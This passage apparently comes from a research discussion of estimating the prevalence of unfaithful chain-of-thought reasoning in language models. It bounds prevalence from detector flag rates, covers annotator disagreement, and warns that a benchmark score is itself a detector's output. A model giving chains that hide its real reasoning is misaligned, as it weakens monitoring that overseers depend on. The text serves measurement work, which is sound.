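The flag rate on natural chains still limits the prevalence, as in the bounds that allow any shared errors. If a detector flags 12% of natural chains and has a sensitivity of 0.80 but an unknown specificity, the prevalence is between 0%, if every flag is false, and 15%, if every flag is correct. If the sensitivity on natural chains could be as low as 0.40, the upper limit doubles to 30%. These limits are wide, but they hold even if the faithful chains in the hint collection don't resemble natural ones.

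Auditing natural chains would narrow the range, but the estimate would still depend on whose labels the audit uses. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a language model to identify educational posts, then used human labels to correct the model's count. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's. Annotators could disagree at least as much about the same chains if some define unfaithfulness as omission and others define it as missing attribution.

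Labels produced by another detector would be worse. FaithCoT-Bench's public release includes a score called "soft_faithfulness", which Angdembay and colleagues found is the output of a detector. One signal had a correlation of 0.87 with that score but did no better than chance against the human labels. A team that calibrated its detector on such a score could get a precise estimate of how often the two detectors agree without learning how many chains are unfaithful.
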